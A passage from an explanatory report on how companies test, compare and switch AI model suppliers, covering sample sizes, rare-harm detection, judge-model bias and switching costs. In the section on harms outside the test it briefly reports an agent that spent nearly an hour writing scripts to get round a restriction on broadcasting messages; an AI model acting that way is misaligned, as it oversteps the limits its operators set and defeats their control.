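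Later accounts suggest that testing has become more formal, at least at software companies. In July 2024 Asana, which makes project management software, published a playbook for trying out new models (Portnoy, 2024, *Asana's LLM testing playbook*). By April 2026 it had built its own evaluation framework because new models were arriving so quickly that it needed a cheap, repeatable test (Asana, 2026). Shopify thinks that companies relying on vibe tests have a false sense of security.

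*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change, based on interviews with 20 builders of coding agents between February and May 2026. Teams increasingly decided how they would evaluate an agent before building it, and one had a benchmark for almost every feature. But 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies, and teams can run code to see whether it works, but they can't check the fairness of a claims letter that way.

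Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement may be a sound response to tasks with no single right answer. At a company that makes voice controls for cars, engineers watched the system do something only roughly related to a request and called it a bug, but the person who made the request was delighted. To use a metric, somebody would have had to decide beforehand which of them was right. The researchers work in human-computer interaction, a field that specialises in the kind of qualitative methods they recommend, so they may be inclined to see a need for such methods.

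An experiment in *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that personal tests pick up something real. The researchers compared GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o on short coding problems, using judge models that took the point of view of a particular kind of user. Judging for a beginner, the models preferred GPT-5.1 in 9% of comparisons with the original wording, and in 94% after a model had rewritten the problems to suit a beginner. When the problems were rewritten without tailoring them, the figure was 8%. No real beginners took part, and GPT-5.1 was one of the judges. The result also counts against vibe checks by a single engineer, because if the choice of model depends this much on who is asking, an engineer's favourite may not suit the adjusters.

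Every study since 2024 has found teams still using informal checks, but they may do so only because they are short of time. Companies with plenty of resources offer better evidence. Shopify and GitHub have replaced casual impressions with records and statistics, yet both still depend on people to decide what a good answer is. Among Lyu and colleagues' well-resourced teams, 18 of 20 interviewees had no way they trusted to tell whether an agent's work was good. The insurer could probably automate checking that a letter states the right sum, but it will still need adjusters to judge whether the letter explains a refusal decently.

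### Harms outside the test

All these methods favor models that do visibly well on the team's own tasks. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 29 people ranked five groups of challenges in building agents. Technical performance, which includes reliability and speed, came first for 38%, compliance and user trust for 17%, and transparency and governance for 3%. These rankings show what people find hard, not how they choose a model. A team whose lawyers have already dealt with compliance might rank it last and still take it seriously when choosing a model.

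In interviews, teams said they currently put correct output ahead of security, even though 69% of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data. They mostly dealt with the risk by restricting their agents. Six teams let their agents read information but not change anything, and three ran them in an isolated copy of their systems. One team with medical records relied on a contract that stops the supplier from training on them.

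Like the human checks that a16z's executives relied on, these restrictions protect customers but mean that a supplier gets little credit for a better-behaved model. Some misbehaviour could even help a model win a trial that counts only finished tasks. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it got round a restriction on broadcasting messages, which such a trial would have scored as a success.

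GitHub's minimum for recall shows how a test can rule out a model that does too much harm. Suppose its scanner raises 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real keys. Model A removes 855 of the 900 false alarms but also hides eight real keys. Model B removes only 720 false alarms and hides two real keys. A rule that the system must keep at least 95% of real keys eliminates Model A, even though it removes more false alarms. An insurer could limit wrongful refusals in the same way, provided its golden set contains enough valid claims that a model might refuse. Such a limit wouldn't help with the one-in-10,000 disclosure, which a golden set would probably miss, as a trial would.

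## How much a private test can tell a buyer

A private test uses only a sample of the buyer's own work, so the score depends partly on which cases are in the sample. In the trial of summaries for funding applications, reviewers preferred GPT-4o to Gemini in eight of 10 pairs. Two equally good models would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

### The margin around one score

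Suppose adjusters read 100 draft letters from one model and accept 85 of them. If the letters are a random sample of the insurer's work, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036

where *p* is the share accepted and *n* the number of letters. About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin is 7 points either way. The model's true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Grading 400 letters instead of 100 only halves the margin, to 3.5 points.

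The formula doesn't apply to a hand-picked golden set, because nobody can say what its cases are a sample of. This is a good reason to sample real cases, as Shopify now does.

### Telling two models apart

A comparison needs far more cases than a single score. By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size the buyer cares about (its power). If each model gets its own cases, the number of cases per model is

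*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. To tell a model that scores 85% from one that scores 88%, the insurer needs 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1056) / 0.0009, or about 2,030 letters per model.

It needs fewer if both models answer the same cases. Then only the cases where one model succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison. If *d* is the share of such cases, the formula becomes

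*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose the better model alone succeeds on 6% of letters and the weaker one alone succeeds on 3%. The models then differ on 9% of letters, the gap is still three points, and the insurer needs 7.85 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 780 letters. If an adjuster who costs $40 an hour takes five minutes to grade a letter, grading both models' drafts costs about $5,200. Testing the models on separate cases would raise that to about $13,600.

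Sharing cases helps because models tend to fail on the same ones. If their failures were unrelated, these two models would differ on 23% of letters and the insurer would save nothing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Sharing cases cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15 for the median pair, and by between 1.33 and 5.39 across all pairs.

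The same formulas give the smallest gap that a test of a given size can reliably detect. The figures here are for a model that scores 85% and one that scores higher.

| Cases per model | Separate cases | Same cases, models differ on 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 points | 8 points |
| 300 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 3 points |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 2 points |

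Some published benchmarks are too small to support the rankings people draw from them. *PolyRoute* (2026), a 12-language benchmark with 322 test questions, includes this calculation for its own leaderboard, at a stricter significance level of 1%. Its five best fine-tuned systems (models with extra training for the task) differed on 3.6% of questions on average, so the test could separate two of them only if they were at least 3.6 points apart, but the largest gap between any two was 2.8 points.

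A live A/B test can't compare models on the same cases, because each customer deals with only one version. Detecting the two-point gap that Intercom reported between its own model and GPT-5.4 would take about 7,900 conversations per version, which a mid-sized insurer might need months to collect.

A buyer can sometimes accept less certainty. If the insurer has no model yet and the two candidates cost the same, it can pick the higher scorer. If both models are tested on the same 100 letters and the true gap is three points, it would pick the better model about 80% of the time, see a tie 8% of the time and pick the worse one 12% of the time. Picking the worse one would lose it only three points. A company that would have to rebuild its software to change models has more to lose from a false result, so the larger test is probably worth the cost.

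Testing more models makes a lucky result more likely. If five models are equally good, there is about a 29% chance that at least one of the ten pairs will look different at the 5% level. Requiring significance at the 1% level for each pair brings that chance below 10%, but raises the number of letters needed from 780 to about 1,170. The winner's score also tends to be too high, for the same reason that suppliers gained from entering several variants in Chatbot Arena. If five equally good models are graded on the same 100 letters and each pair differs on 9% of them, the top score will average about 2.5 points above that model's true rate. An insurer that wants to tell its board how good the chosen model is should grade it again on new letters.

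### Harms too rare for the test

If a model causes some harm at rate *p*, the chance that it causes none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none of 300 letters discloses another customer's details, a true rate of 1% is still barely plausible. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the highest plausible rate after *n* cases with no failures at about 3/*n*.

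An insurer that graded 500 letters and found no disclosures could rule out only rates above about 0.6%. At Allstate's volume of 50,000 messages a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean 300 disclosures daily. The insurer would have to check about 30,000 letters to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 10,000.

Comparing two suppliers on such a harm is even harder. By the formula for separate cases, a buyer would need about 235,000 letters per model to tell a model that discloses details in one letter in 5,000 from one that does so in one in 10,000. A buyer therefore can't realistically use its own trial to pick the supplier whose model discloses details half as often.

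The same problem affects limits on more common harms, such as GitHub's rule that a system must keep a minimum share of real keys. In the earlier example, Model B hid two of 100 real keys and passed a 95% rule. But two misses in 100 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 7%, so Model B might well break the rule in use. An insurer that wanted to be 95% sure that a model wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of valid claims would need at least 59 valid claims in its golden set, and the model would have to get every one right.

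There are two partial ways round this, and the first is to test where the harm is likely. Suppose a model mixes up customers only when two claimants share a surname, as they do in 1% of claims. If it makes this mistake in one letter in 10,000 overall, it makes it in one in 100 of the letters about those claims, so testing 300 of them would probably reveal it. But the engineers can only test for failures they have thought of beforehand.

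The other is to have a judge model screen far more letters than people could. If it reads 30,000 drafts and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, adjusters have about 300 false alarms to check. The insurer also needs to estimate how many bad letters the judge misses, which it can do by planting some with known disclosures.

### Labelling fewer cases

Experts' time is usually the expensive part of a private test, and much of it goes to cases that don't help compare the models. One model succeeds and the other fails on only about 70 of the 780 shared letters. When a task has short answers, such as sorting claims into categories, engineers can remove most of the unhelpful cases before an expert sees them by discarding those where both models gave the same answer.

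Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend this idea to any number of models with a method called Select-LLM:

1. Engineers run every candidate model on every case. A program scores how similar each pair of answers is, from 0 to 1.
2. Each model starts with the same probability of being the best.
3. For each case, the program multiplies the probabilities of every two models by the similarity of their answers and adds up the results. It picks the case with the lowest total, which is where the likeliest winners disagree most.
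4. An expert supplies the right answer to that case. The program raises the probability of each model according to how close its answer was, multiplying it by exp(*s*/*τ*), where *s* is the similarity to the expert's answer and *τ* controls how much one case counts. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the labelling budget runs out, and returns the model with the highest probability.

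Suppose the insurer has three models, each with a probability of one-third. On one claim all three give the same category, so the total is 1. On another, models A and B agree and C differs, so the total is 5/9, or 0.56, and the program sends that claim to an adjuster. If the adjuster agrees with A and B, and *τ* is 0.5, their probabilities rise to 47% each and C's drops to 6%. A claim where only C differs now totals 0.88. The program would instead choose a claim where A and B disagree, which totals 0.50 if C agrees with A.

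Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with stored answers from 156 models. For each dataset they drew 1,000 random sets of 200 to 1,000 cases and counted how many labels each method needed to find the best model every time. Select-LLM needed fewer than the strongest of five alternatives on every dataset. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on translation from Russian to 81.8% on news summaries. Select-LLM also needed fewer labels in 68 of 69 comparisons when the goal was only to find a model within 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the best.

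Stopping labelling early can be risky. On a set of school maths problems, when Select-LLM was picking the best model in 70% of draws, its choice in the worst 5% of draws scored at least 14.4% below the best model. The gap was only 2.4% for random labelling with the same budget. Select-LLM's gap dropped to 2.2% once it picked the best model in 80% of draws. A real buyer can't tell which of these points it has reached, because the method has no rule yet for when to stop.

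The method also needs a right answer for each case, reliable experts, and a fixed set of models and cases. Durmazkeser and colleagues did not test it with people's preferences or judge models. Claims letters fit these conditions poorly because two letters can have nearly the same wording even when one approves a claim and the other refuses it. The insurer could use Select-LLM for sorting claims, but it would have to rely on adjusters' grades for letters.

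The selected cases are a poor measure of how good the winner is. These are the cases on which strong models disagree, so they are harder than the insurer's usual work. The model that does best on 500 stored cases could also do worse than another on the next 500. The insurer would still need a random sample to put a margin of error around the winner's score.

### Hiding the supplier's name

Adding test cases doesn't correct a bias in the grading. A grader who knows which supplier wrote a draft letter may let the supplier's reputation affect the score, and this happens with judge models as well as people.

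In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then judged the 30 posts without names, with the true names and with two sets of false names. Claude picked its own post as best 47% of the time without names, 60% with true names and 18% when the researchers labelled its posts "Gemini". Gemini picked its own post 45% of the time without names but 11% when its posts carried its name. Scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed less, by at most 12 points out of 100.

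The test used only ten titles, and it changed the names on all the posts at once. When Claude's posts were labeled Gemini, ChatGPT's were labeled Claude, so Claude's posts may have lost votes partly because a rival's posts had gained a better label.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, criticise that design because it does not separate a model's preference for its own work from the effects of a name's reputation and the text's style. In their experiment, ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences, so judges could not recognise a model by its writing. The models then judged the selections, some labelled "your own selection" and others "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. Without labels, judges showed no clear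 preference for their own selections after the researchers allowed for quality and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81% of their ratings.

The reputation effect that Chae and colleagues wanted to remove could decide which supplier wins a buyer's test. Both experiments suggest the same remedy, hiding the names.

A model that judges a test in which it also competes can favor its own answers, even when the names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average.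 GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, ranking its own answers at about 1.7 on average when the others ranked them at about 4.7. Revealing the names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places.

This doesn't contradict Chae and colleagues, whose judges saw only lists of ready-made sentences. Judges probably favour writing close to their own style, and they can recognise it without seeing a name. Ansari and colleagues also found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, so a wordy model may beat a concise one just because its answers are longer. Doctors had not finished grading the answers, so the study measures how much the judges disagreed but can't show which were right.

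An insurer with GPT and Claude on its shortlist could use a judge model from a third developer, or use one judge from each developer and ignore the marks each gives its own family. University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of research on how judge models react to an author's identity, suggests running the same evaluation with and without naming each text's source to measure the judge's bias directly. Asking a model which supplier to buy from is worse than asking it to grade drafts. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other developers' models named it in 15%.

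*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how people judge models. In the study, 162 people completed three tasks, including writing a message to an employer, with one of six GPT or Claude models. Before starting, each person saw a page that described their model either accurately, as a newer version, or as an older one. Those who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of seven beforehand, and those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The description had no clear effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people used. How well people did also didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed.

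These were online workers in a single session, and every description, true or false, named a model from the same supplier as the one they used. No published experiment seems to have shown people the same output under rival suppliers' names. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) reports that people preferred text labelled as written by a human, even when the label was false, so suppliers' names probably affect judgments too. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of what people would pay for AI text, hides the suppliers' names because its designers consider brand effects strong, but it doesn't measure them. Nobody knows how many points a famous supplier's name would add to an adjuster's scores.

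An engineer can hide the models' names from the adjusters with little work by giving the drafts code letters, shuffling their order for each claim, removing any mention of the model and keeping the key until the grading is finished. The supplier's name may be useful evidence about things the trial can't measure, such as rare harms or the risk of bankruptcy, but the insurer can consider it separately after the grading.

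### Why results expire

Even a large, blind test describes only one version of a model, running on one host, at the time of the test. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that host the same open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Their scores varied by 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9.5 points is about three questions, and chance could explain much of that spread unless each host was tested many times. The 4.8-point spread on the broader measure is better evidence of real differences between hosts.

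Hosts also differ in ways that a test of answers would miss. For *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), Li, He and colleagues used records from AI Ping, a Chinese service they run that sends requests to many hosts. They found that in late 2025, hosts of the same model tended to charge similar prices but differed in speed, how much text they accepted and how they reported errors. An insurer that tested a model on short claims could find that its host won't accept a 200-page medical file. AI Ping profits from such differences because it sells a way to choose between hosts, and the study did not test the quality of the answers.

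A buyer can check cheaply whether a host runs a model differently from other hosts. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a $7.20 audit of 104 hosted versions of 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter. The auditors asked each version 96 questions with one-word answers, four times, and compared the answers with those of other hosts of the same model on the same day. A host whose answers differ by more than chance would explain is probably running something different. The auditors also stopped OpenRouter from passing requests to another host, which a company running a trial there should do too.

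Test results can also differ between a supplier's API and its finished application. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as chat products with the closest versions available through their APIs. Suppliers generally don't reveal which exact version runs in the chat product, so the comparison can't show whether a difference comes from the model or from the software around it. An insurer choosing a chat product for its adjusters would do better to run the trial in the application they will use.

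With a closed model, the insurer can rerun its own cases every month and compare the results with the original trial. The insurer must allow for the model giving different answers to the same request. If two runs of an unchanged model differed in their marks on 4% of cases, then by the formula for shared cases, rerunning 500 cases would reliably detect a change of about 2.5 points. The insurer could miss a smaller decline in any one month, and would almost certainly miss a new rare harm.

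Version pinning, a supplier's promise to keep serving one fixed version, prevents some of these changes until the supplier retires that version. The median time from release to retirement is 16 months. The insurer can then reuse its golden set but not the adjusters' grades, which apply to letters the old model wrote. To compare two possible replacements as carefully as before, the adjusters would have to grade about 1,560 new drafts.

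## Why companies stay with a known supplier: switching costs and reputation

Regrading drafts is only part of the work of replacing a model. Engineers also rewrite instructions and the software that connects to the model, security staff review the new supplier, and employees learn a new tool. The company also knows less about the new supplier's faults than about its current supplier's. These obstacles probably help explain why only 11% of Menlo's respondents had changed supplier in a year, and why 65% of a16z's executives preferred established software companies.

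### What a move involves

Much of a company's investment is in its prompts, the instructions that its software sends to the model with each request. The insurer's prompt for claims letters might set the tone, list the exclusions a letter may cite and include a few approved letters as examples. Engineers adjust the wording until a particular model follows it reliably, and another model may respond differently to the same wording.

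In 2024, a16z found that most companies built their applications to make swapping models easy. A year later, Wang and colleagues heard that agents had made swapping harder. One executive said that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI" and that changing models could take a lot of engineering time. An agent's steps depend on one another, so small failures add up.

Some engineers told Pan and colleagues that they ran old models beside new ones for a similar reason. Their prompts, tests and surrounding software had come to depend on one model's behaviour. Fine-tuning makes switching even harder, because engineers have to repeat it for each new version. Fourteen of the 20 teams did not fine-tune, partly for this reason.

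*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured the engineering work of moving open-source applications off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. The table gives the median size of 3,931 such code changes, which Kim found by searching GitHub.

| What the application does | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 2 | 6 |
| Works as an agent with tools | 5 | 63 |
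| Searches documents for material to answer from | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Most of these applications (78%) only sent prompts, and their owners could often fix them by changing the model's name. The insurer's claims assistant, which looks up the policy before it writes, is closer to the third row. The figures are rough. Kim found the changes by keyword, and two people who checked a sample of 300 agreed that only 62% were real migrations. Among the real ones, the three heavier kinds of application needed 224–411 new lines. Line counts also leave out testing, which few of these projects seem to have done, since only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned a test suite.

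Besides any work on code, a company that switches has to put the new supplier through the security and legal review that the old one has already passed. Cloud contracts can also discourage switching, because cloud companies often give discounts to customers that promise a minimum yearly spend. Suppose the insurer has promised its cloud company $10 million a year and expects to fall $1 million short. It can then use up to $1 million of models through that cloud at no extra cost, since it owes that money anyway, so a rival sold elsewhere can't be cheaper.

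Office software has a similar effect. If the insurer's word processor comes with an assistant, a separate one has to help the adjusters enough to justify its full price. One of a16z's buyers explained the appeal of Google's models by saying "we're already embedded with Google", from office programs to databases. Costa thinks such bundling matters more for staff tools than for models that companies buy through an API. Staff tools also collect things that are hard to move to a rival. Taboga lists past conversations, permissions, prompt libraries and links to other applications.

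### Two companies that moved

Tursio sells software that answers plain-language questions from a company's databases. It built the product on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI retired on a year's notice. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then withdrew on three months' notice, and moved again to GPT-4.1. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the old prompts passed 98% of Tursio's tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it left out steps that the older model had inferred, such as sorting by date when a user asked about the last three months. Spelling out these steps in the prompts brought the score back to 100%.

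Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. After it built a set of 110 test questions from its customers' past work, a migration took a couple of weeks.

Tursio stayed with OpenAI, but Verint, which sells customer service software, changed developers. Verint has more than a dozen products that run on AI models, and it has to move each to a new model about once a year. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint's internal review of privacy, bias, licences, cost and regional availability left 11 candidates. Two couldn't keep to the output format the product needs, three didn't clearly match the old model's accuracy, and one was too slow. Three people graded 146 answers to find out how far Verint could trust the AI model it used to judge answers.

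Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate of the five models left, but it was in a higher price class than the model it would replace and was available in only one of the four regions Verint needed outside the United States. Verint chose Qwen3-32B, a cheap open-weight model available in all four, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that include files. The old prompt worked surprisingly well with the new models. Qwen3-32B needed a few added examples of the output format, and for Nova 2 Lite, neither rewriting the prompt by hand nor using two automatic prompt tools clearly improved the results.

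Both accounts come from software companies that chose to publish successful migrations, so an insurer would probably find switching harder. Neither account gives a cost in dollars, but if one engineer who costs $4,000 a week had done all of Tursio's work, the short migration would have cost about $8,000 and the long one about $35,000.

### When a cheaper rival pays for itself

Suppose the insurer pays its supplier $2 million a year and a rival offers a similar model for 30% less. The insurer has 40 workflows that use the model, such as drafting letters or sorting claims, and each costs $20,000 to adapt and retest. Switching would cost $800,000 and save $600,000 a year, so the insurer would recover the cost in 16 months.

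That is a long time in this market. The most-used model on OpenRouter usually leads for only a few months, and a typical version stays on sale for 16 months. By the time the insurer recovers its costs, the rival could be withdrawing the model the insurer moved to. The switch can still save money if the rival loses first place, as long as it stays cheaper for similar work, but the insurer's current supplier may soon offer the same saving. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the list price of a given level of quality falls by about 71% a year.

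The result also depends heavily on when the insurer moves and how much of its work it moves.

| What the insurer does | One-off cost | Yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves all 40 workflows | $800,000 | $600,000 | 16 months |
| Moves all 40 when its old model is retiring, and staying would cost $8,000 a workflow anyway | $480,000 extra | $600,000 | About 10 months |
| Moves the 10 workflows that make up 80% of the bill | $200,000 | $480,000 | 5 months |
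| Moves all 40 after its present supplier offers 15% off | $800,000 | $300,000 | 32 months |

Moving only the largest workflows pays back fastest, which is one reason companies add suppliers more often than they replace them. Threatening to leave can be worth more than leaving. In the last row, a 15% discount saves the insurer $300,000 a year with no refitting.

Few projects in Kim's data left their supplier when it retired their model, though that should be the easiest time to leave. Of those that named their new model, 8% changed supplier and another 16% added a second one. Projects whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest. Haste may be part of the reason. Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, and a team with a broken product can restore it fastest by switching to the successor that the supplier recommends. Projects that moved before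 the shutdown changed supplier more often, at 13% against 7%. However, Kim treats these rates as the same, and the 13% is less reliable because more of the early changes turned out not to be real migrations. Many of the projects were also small, so a lower price would have saved them little.

### Cheap entry, then higher prices

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains how sellers respond when switching is expensive. A buyer who has paid to adapt to one seller will accept a higher price from it. If the insurer expects to refit everything again in 16 months, a rival has to save it $800,000 over that time, or $600,000 a year, to win the account. Its present supplier can therefore charge up to $2 million a year for what the rival sells at $1.4 million, 43% more, without losing the insurer.

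Sellers know this, so they compete hard for first purchases. If they can charge new and old customers different prices, Klemperer expects low prices at first and high prices later, as with cheap printers and expensive ink. A seller that has to charge everyone the same price must settle somewhere between the two. The more customers it already has, the higher it sets the price, which lets rivals win new buyers by charging less. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect.

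In the simplest models of switching costs, the low price buyers get at first exactly offsets what they overpay later. In most models buyers lose overall, although Klemperer thought there was little convincing evidence of this from real markets. Farrell and Klemperer point out in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that competition for new customers can be fiercer than ordinary competition.

AI suppliers offer low introductory prices. In August 2025 the US government bought ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for $1 per agency and Gemini for $0.47, according to Costa. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, two heavily used models, launched at promotional prices that their developers raised once customers had adopted them. Zhang and colleagues found that these two increases were enough to make usage-weighted prices of models already on sale rise by about 11% a year.

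Most list prices hardly change, however, so a supplier that wants to charge existing customers more is more likely to do so by pricing its next model higher. Verint, for example, found that the successor to its Claude model was in a higher price class. But according to Taboga's figures, while the price of Anthropic's leading model rose from $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in January 2025 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $10 and $50 in July 2026 (Claude Fable 5), the price of OpenAI's fell from $15 and $60 (o1-preview) to $5 and $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The newer models also do far more, so even Anthropic's increase is weak evidence that it was exploiting customers who couldn't leave.

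Public prices fit Klemperer's single-price case better than the pattern of cheap printers and expensive ink, since everyone pays the same rate per token. While the market grows this fast, suppliers also have more to gain from attracting new buyers than from charging existing ones more, which probably keeps prices down. Klemperer expects low initial prices followed by high ones to be clearest where sellers negotiate with each customer. Large companies buy models this way, but their renewal prices are private.

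### What a name can guarantee

A buyer may also stay because it trusts the supplier. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when such trust is reasonable. They assume that no court enforces promises and that buyers can't judge quality before they pay. They also assume that if a seller cheats one buyer, every buyer hears of it and stops buying.

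Even this threat isn't enough if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because the seller then has no future profit to lose by delivering something worse. Buyers can prevent such cheating by paying more than the good costs to make, as long as the profit the seller expects from future sales is worth more than the gain from cheating now. A high price can therefore be part of what makes a known supplier reliable. Advertising spending that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market has a similar effect.

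Suppose a supplier makes a profit of $100,000 a year on the insurer's account and values future money at an interest rate of 10%. The account is worth $1 million to it ($100,000 / 0.10). The supplier could save money by quietly running a cheaper, compressed version of the model. If *M* is the yearly profit from honest service, *r* the interest rate and *q* the yearly chance that the customer both notices and leaves, cheating pays when the yearly saving is greater than

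*Mq* / *r*

In Klein and Leffler's case, *q*, the chance that cheating loses the customer in a given year, is 1. The saving from cheating would have to exceed $1 million a year, ten times the honest profit, to be worthwhile. If the insurer has a 10% chance of noticing in any year and only a 20% chance of leaving if it notices, *q* is 0.02, and cheating is worthwhile if it saves more than $20,000 a year.

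Buyers may not notice because they can't trace a fault to its source. Klein and Leffler point out that when customers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, so each firm has little reason to be careful. A wrong claims letter could come from the model, the host that runs it, the search tool or the insurer's own prompt. One application in Kim's data identified dog breeds. After its model was retired, the software hid the error and told every user that their dog was a golden retriever. In about 8% of the real migrations that Kim's checkers examined, the software hid a failure in some way.

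Switching costs also weaken the guarantee, because they make dissatisfied customers less likely to leave. A newcomer who sees many large companies using a model should therefore give more weight to those that chose it recently.

A supplier's concern for its reputation may also protect its customers but not third parties. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) examines how the share prices of British firms reacted when financial regulators penalised them. Firms that had harmed customers or investors suffered a reputational loss nearly nine times the fine, while firms that had harmed third parties suffered none. If an insurer's AI model puts one policyholder's details in another's letter, the person whose details were exposed is the insurer's customer but a third party to the model's supplier. The supplier would suffer only if the insurer traced the mistake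 and took its business elsewhere.

### What makes leaving easier

Some companies have built their systems to avoid depending on one supplier. JPMorgan gave more than 200,000 employees a portal that can switch between models, and its data chief said the bank didn't want to be "beholden to any one model provider", as Costa reports. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, originally used only OpenAI's models. It added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025, after seven models, three of them from developers other than OpenAI, beat its original system on Harvey's own legal benchmark.

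Routing software makes this cheaper by choosing a model for each request. In one common arrangement, a cheap model answers first and an expensive one takes over if a check rejects the answer. Suppose the insurer's cheap model costs 4 cents a letter and its expensive one 20 cents, and the check accepts 70% of the cheap model's drafts. The average letter costs 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10 cents, half the cost of using the expensive model for every letter. Costa cites research in which one router cut costs by 85% on a conversation test but by 45% on an academic knowledge test, so the insurer would have to measure the saving on its own letters. It would also need a check that can detect bad letters.

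A router can redirect a request instantly, but engineers still have to write and test prompts for every model it uses. They also have to do this with common interfaces such as OpenRouter's, which let software send requests to different suppliers in one format. Only 3% of the migrations in Kim's data took place in software that already had a common interface. Kim concludes that having one makes the fix smaller, but the median fix was 20 lines with a common interface and eight without, probably because larger applications are more likely to have one. Projects with a common interface were about as late to migrate as the others.

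The falling shares of early leaders are weak evidence that customers can leave. In the Menlo figures that Costa collects, OpenAI's share of company spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. But company spending on generative AI grew about 22-fold over those years, so OpenAI could have lost that share without losing any customers. Under Klemperer's fat-cat effect, a leader with many locked-in customers would be expected to lose share. Harvey's tests are better evidence, because there a company with an established supplier moved some of its work.

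AI may reduce the cost of changing supplier. In Kim's data, 43% of the changes were marked as written with help from an AI coding assistant. *What a diff makes* (2025), a study of using AI to update software, reports model fees of between $0.41 and $3.79 for one application. These fees exclude the time people spend checking the result, and the study covered code in general, so it provides little evidence about refitting prompts. Casey and colleagues found automatic prompt tools disappointing, and only 9% of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey used one. So far, AI assistance has not led many of Kim's projects to change supplier.

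Testing will probably remain the expensive part of switching. Of the $20,000 that the insurer spends on each workflow, about $5,200 might go to adjusters who grade two models' drafts. If AI cut the rest by 90%, moving a workflow would cost about $6,700, and the insurer would recover the cost of moving all 40 in a little over five months instead of 16. The present supplier could then charge only about 14% more than the rival, instead of 43%, before the insurer would save money by leaving.

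## What buyers ask for in contracts and tenders

The insurer can write the supplier's promises into a contract and demand documents before signing it, whereas Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation assumes that no court enforces a seller's promises. The promises and documents might protect the insurer from faults that a trial would miss, such as the one letter in 10,000 that discloses another customer's details. Whether they do depends on what each document is evidence of: how well the model does the buyer's task, how the model behaves, or only how the supplier runs its business.

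### Questionnaires and certificates

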